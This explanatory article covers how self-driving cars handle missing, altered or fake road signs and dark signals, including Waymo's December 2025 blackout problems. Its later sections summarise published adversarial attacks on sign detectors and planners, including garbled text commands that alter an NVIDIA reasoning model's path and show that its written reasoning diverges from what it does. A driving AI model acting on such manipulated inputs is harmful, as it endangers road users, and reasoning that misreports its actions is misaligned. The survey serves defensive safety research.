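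NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end system with a second, safety-certified one that has its own perception and planning. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the second system as a "classical safety stack" that runs in parallel. Chief executive Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. A second perception system could catch obstacles that the end-to-end model misses, but it is far more complex than a lidar check that only brakes, and therefore harder to verify.

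### Shared failures and false alarms

Two detectors provide much less protection if the same conditions cause both to fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving. If two subsystems each failed in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If 1% of the failures had a shared cause, such as a dirty sensor housing, both would fail about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often.

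Fog is one such cause. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. Their simulated lidar would then reach 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. The algorithm needs a point on the road to start from, and the nearest is 3.9 metres away, so it wouldn't work in dense fog. Neither Simplex study tested sensor failures, and the guarantees exclude them. A check that uses radar would still give some protection in fog, but it would need its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes to survive other shared faults.

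Phantom braking also returns, because a check without labels can't distinguish a plastic bag or a cloud of steam from something dangerous. A lidar that turns ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour. If one scan in 100,000 shows a false obstacle in the car's path, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every three hours. Waiting for more scans would remove some false alarms but delay the braking. A better compromise is to limit the check to a narrow region that the car is about to enter and leave everything further away to the planner.

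### An empty junction with a stop sign

A geometric check also can't detect a legal duty. Suppose the main system misses a stop sign and the car approaches an empty junction at 13.9 m/s. The signpost is solid, but it stands beside the lane. The RSS distance doesn't apply because there is nothing to hit, and Perception Simplex finds no obstacle in the car's path that the main system missed. Neither check responds, so the car drives through without stopping.

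The junction may look empty when it is not. If a building hides a crossing car until the self-driving car is 15 metres from the point where their paths cross, a half-second response leaves about 8 metres for braking. Stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide even on a dry road. Stopping at the line would have given the self-driving car time to detect crossing traffic.

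RSS has rules for priority and for hidden road users, and Waymo's layer checks traffic laws. But both can enforce a duty to stop only if the software has already identified that duty from the sign, the map or other evidence at the junction.

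## When an expected sign or signal is missing

Wind blows stop signs over, branches grow across them and lorries knock them down. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used such losses to question a popular line of research into whether tiny changes to a stop sign can fool a detector. They pointed out that detectors miss some unaltered signs, so designers need a control system that can handle the error safely. Even a perfect detector would not help at a junction that has lost its sign. They therefore saw no obvious benefit in a detector that resists tiny changes better but recognises ordinary signs less well.

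The argument is sound as a design requirement, but it doesn't show that any particular car meets it. Autoware's stop-line module, for instance, relies on its map, so it handles a mapped sign that has fallen but doesn't respond to a standing sign that is missing from the map.

Detection still matters when the planner has a fallback. Suppose a detector misses one standing sign in 1,000, and the fallback fails to make the car yield after one miss in 100. The car then fails to yield at one sign in 100,000. If the detector misses ten times as many signs, the car fails to yield ten times as often. This rate is an average over ordinary misses, and someone who deliberately hides a sign can choose a junction where the fallback is more likely to fail.

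### What can replace the sign

A car that detects no sign can look for other evidence that it has to stop or yield:

- The prior map still works in fog or behind a parked lorry, but it goes out of date.
- A stop line painted across the lane usually survives when the sign falls. Snow, wear or a queue of cars can hide it.
- The shape of the junction gives weaker evidence. A side road that ends at a main road usually has to yield, but at a crossroads of two similar streets the shape reveals little.
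- The behaviour of cross traffic shows what other drivers expect. If several cars cross at 50 km/h without slowing, their drivers probably believe they have priority. An empty road provides no such evidence.

The software can combine these clues using the same odds calculation as for repeated detections. Suppose a car without a map starts with even odds that it must yield. Its road ends at the junction, which is four times as likely if it must yield as if it need not. It also detects a line across its lane, which is six times as likely if it must yield. The odds become 24 to 1, a 96% probability that it must yield. The true probability is slightly lower because road authorities tend to paint lines where side roads end, so the two clues are not fully independent.

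### Updating the belief in a mapped sign

If the map contains a stop sign, the software can start from the probability that the sign is still standing. Suppose this is 0.98. Suppose also that the detector misses 5% of standing signs during a clear approach and never reports a sign where there is none. If the car detects nothing, the new belief is

0.98 × 0.05 / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.71

The sign is still more likely to be standing than gone. With the loss values from the earlier braking example, the car should stop at a belief of 71%, even with another car close behind.

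The result depends heavily on the age of the map. If roadworks have changed the area since the survey and the starting belief is 30%, the same miss reduces it to 2%. The best choice under the same loss values is then to stop when the road is otherwise empty and to ease off when a car is close behind.

The 5% miss rate has to cover a whole approach rather than a single frame, because successive frames are not independent. It also depends on the view. If something partly blocks the sign's location and the detector would miss half of the standing signs there, the belief that the sign is still standing falls only to 96%.

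A fleet can gather better evidence than a single car. If a second car also detects no sign on another day, and its miss is independent of the first, the belief that the sign is still there falls from 71% to 11%. A third independent miss reduces it to 0.6%. But a branch can hide a sign from every car for months, so someone should check the images before deleting the sign from the map.

### Why the duty outlasts the sign

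The probability that the car should yield can stay high even when a stop sign is probably gone. If a lorry knocked down a side road's stop sign last night, drivers on the crossing road may not know, because the sign didn't face them. They still expect traffic from the side road to stop.

The software should track two probabilities, that the sign is there and that cross traffic expects the car to stop. Suppose 60% of missing stop signs have fallen or been stolen, and the authorities removed the rest because they changed who has priority. If the detector misses a sign and the probability that it is there falls to 71%, the probability that cross traffic expects the car to stop is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.6, or 88%. Even when the probability that the sign is there is only 2%, the probability that cross traffic expects a stop is still 61%.

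When a road authority removes a stop sign, it usually makes other changes, such as installing traffic lights, building a roundabout or removing the stop line. If the car detects such a change, it should also lower its belief that the stop rule still applies. A bare post beside an intact stop line suggests that the authority did not remove the sign.

### A speed that allows for what the car can't see

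At a junction with a doubtful sign, the car should assume that others may have priority. It should slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see is clear, yield to anyone approaching on the crossing road, and then proceed. The formula for v_safe in Perception Simplex gives the maximum speed, with the visible distance as D and the response time as L. If the car can see 10 metres ahead, brakes at 4 m/s² and responds in 0.5 seconds, the maximum is 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it falls to 23 km/h.

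| Visible distance | Maximum approach speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 17 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h |
| 30 m | 49 km/h |
| 40 m | 58 km/h |

These speeds are enough for a stationary obstacle in the lane, but cross traffic is moving too. Suppose the car is travelling at 26 km/h and is 10 metres from a crossing lane 4 metres wide. The car is 5 metres long, so it has to travel 19 metres to clear the lane, which takes 2.7 seconds. A crossing vehicle at 50 km/h covers 37 metres in that time. The car therefore has to see at least 37 metres along the crossing road, plus a margin, before it continues.

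If a building blocks that view, the car should stop at the line and creep forward until it can see far enough. Starting from rest 3 metres before the lane and accelerating at 2 m/s², it takes 3.5 seconds to clear the lane, so it needs 48 metres of view. Stopping lets the car look for longer and from a better position, but it doesn't reduce the distance the car has to see.

If the road turns out to have no stop sign, slowing gently from 50 to 26 km/h and speeding up again takes only two to three seconds longer than driving straight through. Braking late is much worse, particularly with a motorcycle behind, so the car should start slowing gently as soon as an expected sign fails to appear.

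### Traffic law without signs or signals

Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code sets out who yields at a junction without signs. A driver must yield to a vehicle that has already entered from another road. If two vehicles arrive together, the driver on the left must yield to the one on the right. However, a driver whose road ends at the junction must yield to traffic on the road that continues. If traffic signals have failed, drivers must stop and may proceed with caution when it is safe.

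California also has a default limit of 15 mph (24 km/h) for blind junctions without signs or signals. It applies when a driver within 100 feet (30 metres) of the junction can't see traffic for 100 feet along the crossing roads. The limit is close to the 26 km/h calculated above.

A missing sign may excuse a driver from a penalty, but it does not make the junction safe. The Texas Transportation Code, for example, bars enforcement of a rule that requires a sign unless the sign was in its proper position and legible to an ordinarily observant person. A driver who passes a fallen stop sign may have a defence to a ticket, but still has the general duties to yield and to drive at a safe speed.

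Under German law, by contrast, the priority signs at a junction apply when its traffic lights are off. Many junctions have these signs on the same poles as the lights. A driver on the priority road does not have to stop. If there are no signs either, vehicles from the right go first. Drivers must also be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, as in the calculation above.

A self-driving car needs different rules for dark traffic signals in Germany and California. Stopping at every dark signal in Germany could surprise the driver behind, but in California it is illegal to follow a priority sign through a dark signal without stopping.

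Under the German rules, a missing sign can also leave two drivers each confident that they have priority. Suppose someone steals the yield sign from a side road that joins a priority road from the right. The driver on the side road sees no sign and may conclude that the default rule applies, so traffic from the right goes first. The driver on the main road still has a priority sign and expects the other to wait. A self-driving car on the side road could correctly apply the default rule to what its sensors detect and still cause a collision.

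### Missing speed limits

A missing speed-limit sign is harder to notice than a missing stop sign, because most stretches of road have no speed-limit sign even when none is missing. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers when they exceed the limit. Under Regulation 2019/2144, the system can get the limit from road signs, electronic map data, signals sent by the road infrastructure, or a combination of these. The driver can override it or switch it off.

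A camera and a map can each supply speed limits that the other misses. The camera can read a temporary sign at roadworks that isn't on the map. The map can supply a limit that isn't posted on a numbered sign, such as the 50 km/h limit that starts at the place-name sign of a German town. It can also supply the limit after the car turns at a junction, when the last sign the camera read applies to a different road.

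A simple system could use a recently read sign if it has one, and otherwise the map. A better system also tracks how likely each source is to be right. Suppose the map shows the speed limit falling from 80 to 50 km/h at a certain point, the probability that a sign stands there is 95%, and the detector would miss 5% of signs at that location. If the detector finds no sign, the probability that one is there falls to 49%.

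The consequences of a wrong choice then favour 50 km/h. With the braking and response time used above, a car needs 73 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 31 metres from 50 km/h. A driver-assistance system can display the doubtful limit and let the driver decide, but a driverless car has to choose. It can slow gradually to avoid braking hard for a sign that may not exist. The limit it chooses is only a maximum, since fog or a blind bend may require a lower speed.

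### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and the first to arrive goes first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

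The cars could also request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car without taking control. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion.

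Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that early in the blackout the cars mostly treated dark junctions as four-way stops and drove on, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, he said, they were encountering more dark signals and sending more requests, and the answers took longer. Jain attributed this to the scale of the blackout and the system's cautious approach to fully dark signals. Nightfall may also have contributed, since an unlit signal is hard to see on an unlit street.

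Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces several of the mayor's text messages from that evening. At 4 p.m., Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Lurie texted its chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but Lurie apparently didn't learn of this immediately. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear.

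### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo at first claimed that its data on the stops was confidential, but disclosed it on 30 January 2026 in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Service Employees International Union's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) reproduces the filing. During the peak of the outage, Waymo's fleet recorded 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of these stops, and Waymo staff or others had to retrieve it manually in the rest.

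The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, appears to have mistaken stops for cars when it described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., so 1,500 long stops would average about two per car.

Waymo says in its filing that the total includes stops for congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic situations, as well as stops at dark signals. It adds that it can't be sure, without a manual review, that the cars needed outside help every time. The figure of 7,000 successful crossings has a similar weakness, because a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then crossed safely may count as a success. The two figures therefore can't be combined into a failure rate.

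According to SFCTA, at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval. At least three hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move, but Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, told the hearing that responders had moved many. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledged in comments to the regulator that the city's own records don't give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected the emergency response, so they can't settle how many cars responders moved.

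*Fast Company* later obtained records from several cities. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian account of its report, says that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, including one call of 53 minutes. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a city statement that most of that time was spent on hold. Calls to 911 rose by 40%, though a blackout would have increased them even without robotaxis.

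### Why the requests piled up

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance workers, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to testimony at the hearing. If all 70 had been available and the cars had made 7,000 crossings within five hours, with one request per crossing, each worker would have received a request every three minutes, which sounds manageable. The backlog therefore probably came from a short peak, slow answers, requests about other problems, or too few workers on duty. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, so the main cause is unclear.

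A peak like this is easy to underestimate because requests normally come from unrelated events. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If each needed help 1% of the time, about 25 would need it at any moment, and 70 workers would almost always be enough. But if a blackout made 15% of the 800 cars in San Francisco need help at once, those 120 requests would be too many for the same workers. Dirt on a sensor housing can similarly cause two detectors that normally fail separately to fail together.

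Asking someone to confirm is reasonable when a single signal appears dark, because the light may be working and red. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is out on an ordinary day. The camera recognises a dark signal 95% of the time and mistakes a working one for dark once in 1,000 times, perhaps because of glare. When the camera reports a dark signal, the probability that the signal is really out is then only about 9%.

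If a third of the city's signals are out, the same camera report implies a 99.8% probability that this signal is out too. A person looking at the same video could add very little, yet the car would still wait for that person's answer. A human driver in a blackout would stop doubting that the signals were out after the second or third dark one, especially if the street lamps were out as well.

### Waymo's changes after the blackout

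Waymo has since made both changes that this calculation suggests. According to its filing, a sudden increase in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Jain told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

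The change addresses uncertainty about whether the signal is out, but the car must still work out whose turn it is. On a gridlocked street, drivers may not go in order of arrival, and police officers may direct traffic by hand, as they did that evening. A car that has correctly classified the signal could still block the junction while waiting for a clear gap.

Marking a region also works only if someone notices the outage and the message reaches the cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. An earthquake could knock out both the power and the mobile network, leaving regional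 alerts and backup teams unable to reach the cars.

A car can avoid some of that dependence by updating its estimate of how many signals are out. If it starts with the one-in-10,000 figure but allows a small probability that the whole district has lost power, a few dark signals in a row will make a district outage the most likely explanation. It can then stop, yield and proceed at the next dark signal without sending a request. If the camera detects a lit signal, the car should obey it even inside a marked region, because crews restore power one area at a time.

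## When a sign may be fake or altered

Unlike wind or a lorry, a person who tampers with a sign can look for a pattern that makes a particular detector fail. A car can also see a genuine sign that doesn't apply to its road.

| Case | What is on the road | Likely effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding attack | A real sign with an added pattern that makes the detector miss it | Drives through a junction without stopping |
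| Appearing attack | A poster or object that the detector reports as a sign, though people may see only a logo or graffiti | Brakes for nothing or adopts a false limit |
| Altered speed limit | A real sign whose number the detector misreads | Drives too fast or too slowly |
| Projected image | Light on a wall, road or screen, perhaps for less than a second | As for an appearing attack, with nothing left to find afterwards |
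| Real sign out of place | A genuine sign, or a picture of one, on a billboard, a shirt or a truck | Brakes for a sign that does not apply |

The last case can happen without an attacker. When an advertisement shows a stop sign, the detector correctly identifies the sign, but the planner would be wrong to treat it as an instruction.

### From a fooled detector to a missed stop

*SoK* recounts that a 2017 paper argued there was "no need to worry" about such attacks in self-driving cars, and that two papers in 2018 responded with successful physical tests. RP2, an attack published in 2018, succeeded 63.5% of the time against a detector at distances of up to 9 metres.

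A rate like that counts individual frames, but a car acts on a track. One of the trackers used in later tests deletes a track only after 40 missed frames in a row. If a pattern hides the sign in 98% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign for any given run of 40 frames is only 45%. *SoK* also ran stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that the results for the detector and for the car often contradicted each other.

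In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed altered stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often four detectors missed them. They then removed the sign from the detector's output at the same rates in a simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and a PID speed controller drove the car. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs of each, and the car never crossed the stop line.

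The attacks' average success rates overstated their strength because they included distances that made no difference. RP2 averaged 71% against YOLOv2, an older detector, but five of the nine distance bands were beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 couldn't detect even an unaltered sign. In the four nearer bands, RP2 averaged 35%. Another attack left the sign detectable in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph had to start braking.

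Wang and colleagues then redesigned two attacks, RP2 and FTE (from 2022), to focus on the distances at which failing to detect the sign determines whether the car can still stop. The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the line.

| Redesigned attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

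The average is about 70%, up from zero. The attacks were least effective at 25 mph because a slower car can brake later, which gives the detector closer views of the sign. Wang and colleagues say they included only combinations in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. That is hard to reconcile with another table showing no violations with unaltered signs at any of the three speeds.

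The original result of zero also depended on how hard the simulated car could brake. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s² but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s², so a car that brakes more gently has to detect the sign from further away, where the attacks work best. At 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's.

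The same redesign increased simulated collisions with a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt from 47% to 82% of runs. A geometric safety check could still detect that pedestrian, but it could not detect a hidden stop sign.

### Tests on commercial cars

Attackers develop most sign attacks on a detector they can study, but carmakers keep their detectors secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well published hiding attacks transfer to commercial cars.

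The researchers set up altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove four popular car models past them at 5 mph (8 km/h). Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers prepared three attacks (RP2, FTE and a 2019 attack called SIB) against each of two public detectors, and tested all 30 combinations of function, attack and detector three times each. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

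Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign function. The other 28 failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. The papers that introduced the three attacks reported an average of 52% against unfamiliar detectors. FTE fooled a commercial car in its own paper but none of these four.

With only three runs per combination, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The tests also measured what the dashboard displayed, which isn't evidence of how a car that brakes for signs would respond.

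### How a sign memory works

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds. They then hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed it.

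Some self-driving cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object after at most about three seconds without a detection. Because a single detection is enough to store a sign, an attack that hides a real sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, while one that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a measure of success for the whole system:

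1. Divide the distance d over which the detector can normally find the sign into n equal segments. In each segment i, measure the share of frames in which the attack works, f_i.
2. Estimate the time t that the system needs to store a sign. At speed v, the car travels vt in that time, so it has d/(vt) opportunities to store the sign, or k = d/(nvt) in each segment.
3. For a hiding attack, multiply the chances of success at every opportunity. For an appearing attack, multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from 1.

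Hiding success = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × f_n^k

Appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − f_n)^k

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, can detect signs from 45 metres away and needs one second to store a sign. It then has three chances to store each sign before passing it. If an attack works in 90% of frames in the far segment, 80% in the middle and 50% close up, its average success rate is 73%. A hiding attack must work in all three segments, so it succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the time. An appearing attack with the same rates needs to work in only one segment, so it succeeds 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 99% of the time.

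The published hiding attacks are much weaker by this measure. The first three rows of the next table show each attack's results against the detector it was designed for. The last row averages the results of all three attacks over six other detectors.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 57% | 7% |
| SIB | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 48% | 5% |
| All three, other detectors | 39% | 13% |

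SIB also has an appearing version. With sign memory, its success rate was 88% against its own detector and 64% against the others.

The formulas treat the opportunities as independent, but a pattern that fools the detector at one moment will probably fool it at the next. The formulas therefore exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of attack. In the example with three opportunities, if the successes overlapped as much as possible, a hiding attack would succeed 50% of the time and an appearing attack 90%, a much smaller gap than the formulas give.

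Memory can't explain every failed attack in the commercial tests. The car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car fooled by two attacks had a memory.

The low test speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on the road. At 5 mph, the car in the example would have about 20 opportunities to store the sign instead of three. By the same formula, the chance of hiding it would fall from 36% to 0.1%.

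The effect of an altered speed limit sign depends on whether the car replaces an earlier reading with a later one. Suppose a car misreads an altered 30 km/h sign as 80 from far away, then reads it correctly from close up. If the first reading stays in memory, the car adopts a limit of 80. Keeping the lower of two conflicting readings would avoid this.

A projected sign may need to appear only briefly to affect a car. The three cars with a memory stored a real sign after one second, so they would probably also store a projected one if their detectors accepted it.

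### Fake signs that look like something else

Older "appearing" attacks, which make a detector detect a sign that isn't there, used noisy patterns that a passer-by might report. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, developed patterns that look like logos or graffiti. Someone could display one on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a shirt without touching a real sign, which also makes the attack harder for road authorities to find.

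In physical tests that varied distance, angle and lighting, detectors reported the false sign 83% of the time on average. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two commercial cars. In a driving simulator, it caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the older attacks caused none.

The 97% fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier than hiding attacks. But the zero for older attacks fits less well, since SIB's appearing version scored 64% against unfamiliar detectors on the sign-memory measure. The two studies used different detectors, and the simulated car may have had no lasting sign memory.

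An attack like this could be dangerous on a fast road. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway that detects a false 5 km/h limit, slows suddenly and gets hit from behind.

### Attacks on end-to-end planners

An end-to-end model may have no separate sign detector, but an attacker can target its choice of path directly. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested four planners that give a learned score to each path in a fixed set of up to 16,384 paths and choose the one with the highest score. With full access to each model, the researchers changed the colour values in the front camera's image by at most 8 levels out of 255. The planners then chose paths that caused collisions in 26% to 51% of the benchmark's scenarios.

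This attack needs access to the camera feed, so it is much harder than sticking a poster on a wall. It still exposes a design fault. Two of the planners include collision risk in their scores, but a network calculates that risk from the same camera features, so the altered image can corrupt it too. None of the four planners independently checks the chosen path afterwards with simple geometry.

Some end-to-end models also accept text. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning along with a path. The researchers garbled the text commands with misspellings, scrambled words and odd capital letters. In simulated driving, this changed the car's path in up to 72% of cases and the model's reasoning in up to 62%.

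The two changes were only weakly related. A model could write that it was slowing for a vehicle and still drive differently, so its written reasoning is a poor check on its path. A simple rule-based text filter substantially reduced the problem. Neither this study nor the one by Bouzidi and colleagues used altered road signs, so their success rates don't predict how an end-to-end car would respond to a fake stop sign.

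### Why a high score is no defence

A calibrated confidence score tells a planner how often ordinary detections with that score are correct. Even if 95% of a detector's reports at 0.95 are correct on normal roads, that percentage doesn't apply to a poster designed to score 0.95.

A successful fake gets a high score about as often as a real sign does, so the likelihood ratio between the two in the odds calculation from earlier sections is about 1. A score of 0.99 is good evidence that the image looks like a stop sign to the detector, but it doesn't help the car decide whether the sign is genuine. Neither recalibration nor a higher operating threshold can fix this.

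Other evidence can help the planner judge whether a sign is genuine. Suppose genuine stop signs outnumber convincing fakes by 1,000 to 1, and the car detects one that isn't on its map. If the map lacks 2% of genuine signs and all fakes, the odds that the sign is genuine fall to 20 to 1. If there is also no junction nearby, and this is true of 1% of genuine stop signs and half of the fakes, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a 29% probability that the sign is genuine.

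With the loss values from the earlier braking example, the car should stop if the road behind is clear and ease off if another car is close behind. Those values assume that a missed sign could lead to a collision at a junction. If no traffic can cross the car's path, the loss from ignoring the sign is much smaller, and easing off may be enough whether or not a car is close behind.

The calculation would go wrong at roadworks, where a genuine stop sign is often both unmapped and far from a junction, so the two clues aren't independent. Cones or a worker beside the road would be evidence that the sign is real.

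### Checks that an attacker must also defeat

A confirmation time can reject a projected image that lasts half a second, but it does nothing against a poster that stays in place.

The way an image grows as the car approaches is harder to fake. A 25 cm wide picture of a stop sign, seen from 10 metres, looks as large as a 75 cm sign at 30 metres. After the car drives 5 metres, the real sign looks 20% larger and the picture looks twice as large. A picture on a truck that stays the same distance ahead doesn't grow. The software can make this comparison with a single camera if it knows the car's speed.

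Lidar can directly measure the distance to an apparent sign and show whether a flat plate of the right size is there. This test rules out a projection on a wall or a small logo on a shirt, but not a stolen stop sign on a post.

To recognize a stolen sign, the car has to consider where the sign is. A stop sign usually stands beside the lane, faces approaching traffic and has a junction or stop line nearby. A sign that moves with the traffic normally doesn't apply to the road. But school buses and road workers carry stop signs that drivers must obey, and a filter that discarded every moving stop sign would make the car pass stopped school buses.

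A prior map helps against both kinds of attack. If someone hides a stop sign, the planner can still use the map to know it must stop. If someone puts up a fake sign, the planner can doubt it because the map shows no sign there. However, an update based on reports from other cars could add the fake sign to the map. *SoK* identifies over-the-air map updates as another possible route for attackers, which researchers had not yet explored in 2022.

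Many ordinary cars may not make these comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States offer sign recognition. For 12 of them, the websites and manuals the researchers read mentioned only cameras, though carmakers may not publish every source they use.

### Making the detector harder to fool

Defences have received less attention than attacks. Of the 53 papers that *SoK* reviewed, 48 presented new attacks and eight presented effective new defences.

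In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tried to improve the recognition network itself. They trained networks to connect each sign with both its class label and a written description of its shape, colours and symbols. The training included no attacked signs.

The tests used two sets of sign images with added shadows, patches of light or printed patterns. The method improved accuracy against every attack with all four networks, by as much as 13 percentage points. Each of nine other defences reduced accuracy in at least one case. Many errors still remained with the new method. Its largest improvement against shadows raised accuracy from 61% to 74%.

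A physical test used a 35 mph sign with two printed bars stuck on it, photographed from four distances. The four networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with the new training.

The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. All 16 readings involved the same sign and pattern, so they aren't independent. The longest distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 15 m/s covers in about 0.3 seconds. MohajerAnsari and colleagues prepared the attacks against other networks and left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

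Sign memory makes a partial defence more useful against attacks that hide a real sign than against attacks that make a fake one appear. The detector needs to recover a hidden sign only once during the approach, but it has to reject a fake sign every time.

### Slower on one sign, faster only with corroboration

No single check catches every fake, so the planner can limit what one sign is allowed to change. For example, it can let a single sign slow the car down, but speed up only if another source confirms the sign.

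| Evidence | Response under the rule |
|---|---|
| One sign lowers the speed limit | Slow down gradually |
| One sign raises the speed limit | Keep the lower limit until another source agrees |
| The camera detects a stop sign that is not on the map | Ease off and look for more evidence, then stop if the belief and the costs justify it |
| The map has a stop sign that the camera does not detect | Keep the duty to stop |

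The last row applies the rule to hiding attacks. A missing detection alone isn't enough to cancel a stop, because it would let the car go faster.

The rule works because obeying an altered sign is more dangerous than doubting a genuine one. Suppose an altered sign raises the limit from 50 to 80 km/h. If the car obeys it, its stopping distance increases from 31 to 73 metres, using the earlier braking figures. If the sign is genuine and the car stays at 50 km/h for another 500 metres while waiting for corroboration, it loses less than 14 seconds.

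The second source has to be one the same attacker probably can't change. Two matching posters on opposite sides of the road may come from the same person, and two cameras can make the same mistake about one poster. A recent map is better evidence, especially if the type of road also fits the higher limit.

A car that can't find corroboration might stay too slow for too long, which would be dangerous at 50 km/h on a motorway where others drive at 120. The rule therefore needs more than one possible source of corroboration. If the map is out of date, for example, the car could use the layout of the road. The speed of other traffic is weaker evidence, because drivers often exceed the limit.

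The rule should also limit how much braking a single sign can cause. For an implausible limit such as 5 km/h on a motorway, the car could slow gently, at 1 m/s², while it checks the sign. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), it would slow to 27 m/s in three seconds and travel about 85 metres, which may be enough to recognise that the supposed sign is part of a billboard.

### Attacks that exploit caution

An attacker who knows that a car slows down easily can exploit this to stop traffic. *SoK* lists stranding a car as a separate attack goal, alongside collisions and traffic violations. It cites attacks that make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there or a traffic light that stays red. The car then waits and blocks the traffic behind it.

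Some attacks of this kind work without fooling the detector. *Too Afraid to Drive*, the study that describes Apollo's watch list at stop signs, searched for them with a testing tool called PlanFuzz. The tool adds ordinary objects to a scene, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, and checks whether the planner gives up a manoeuvre without good reason. It found nine such faults in three planners from open-source driving systems.

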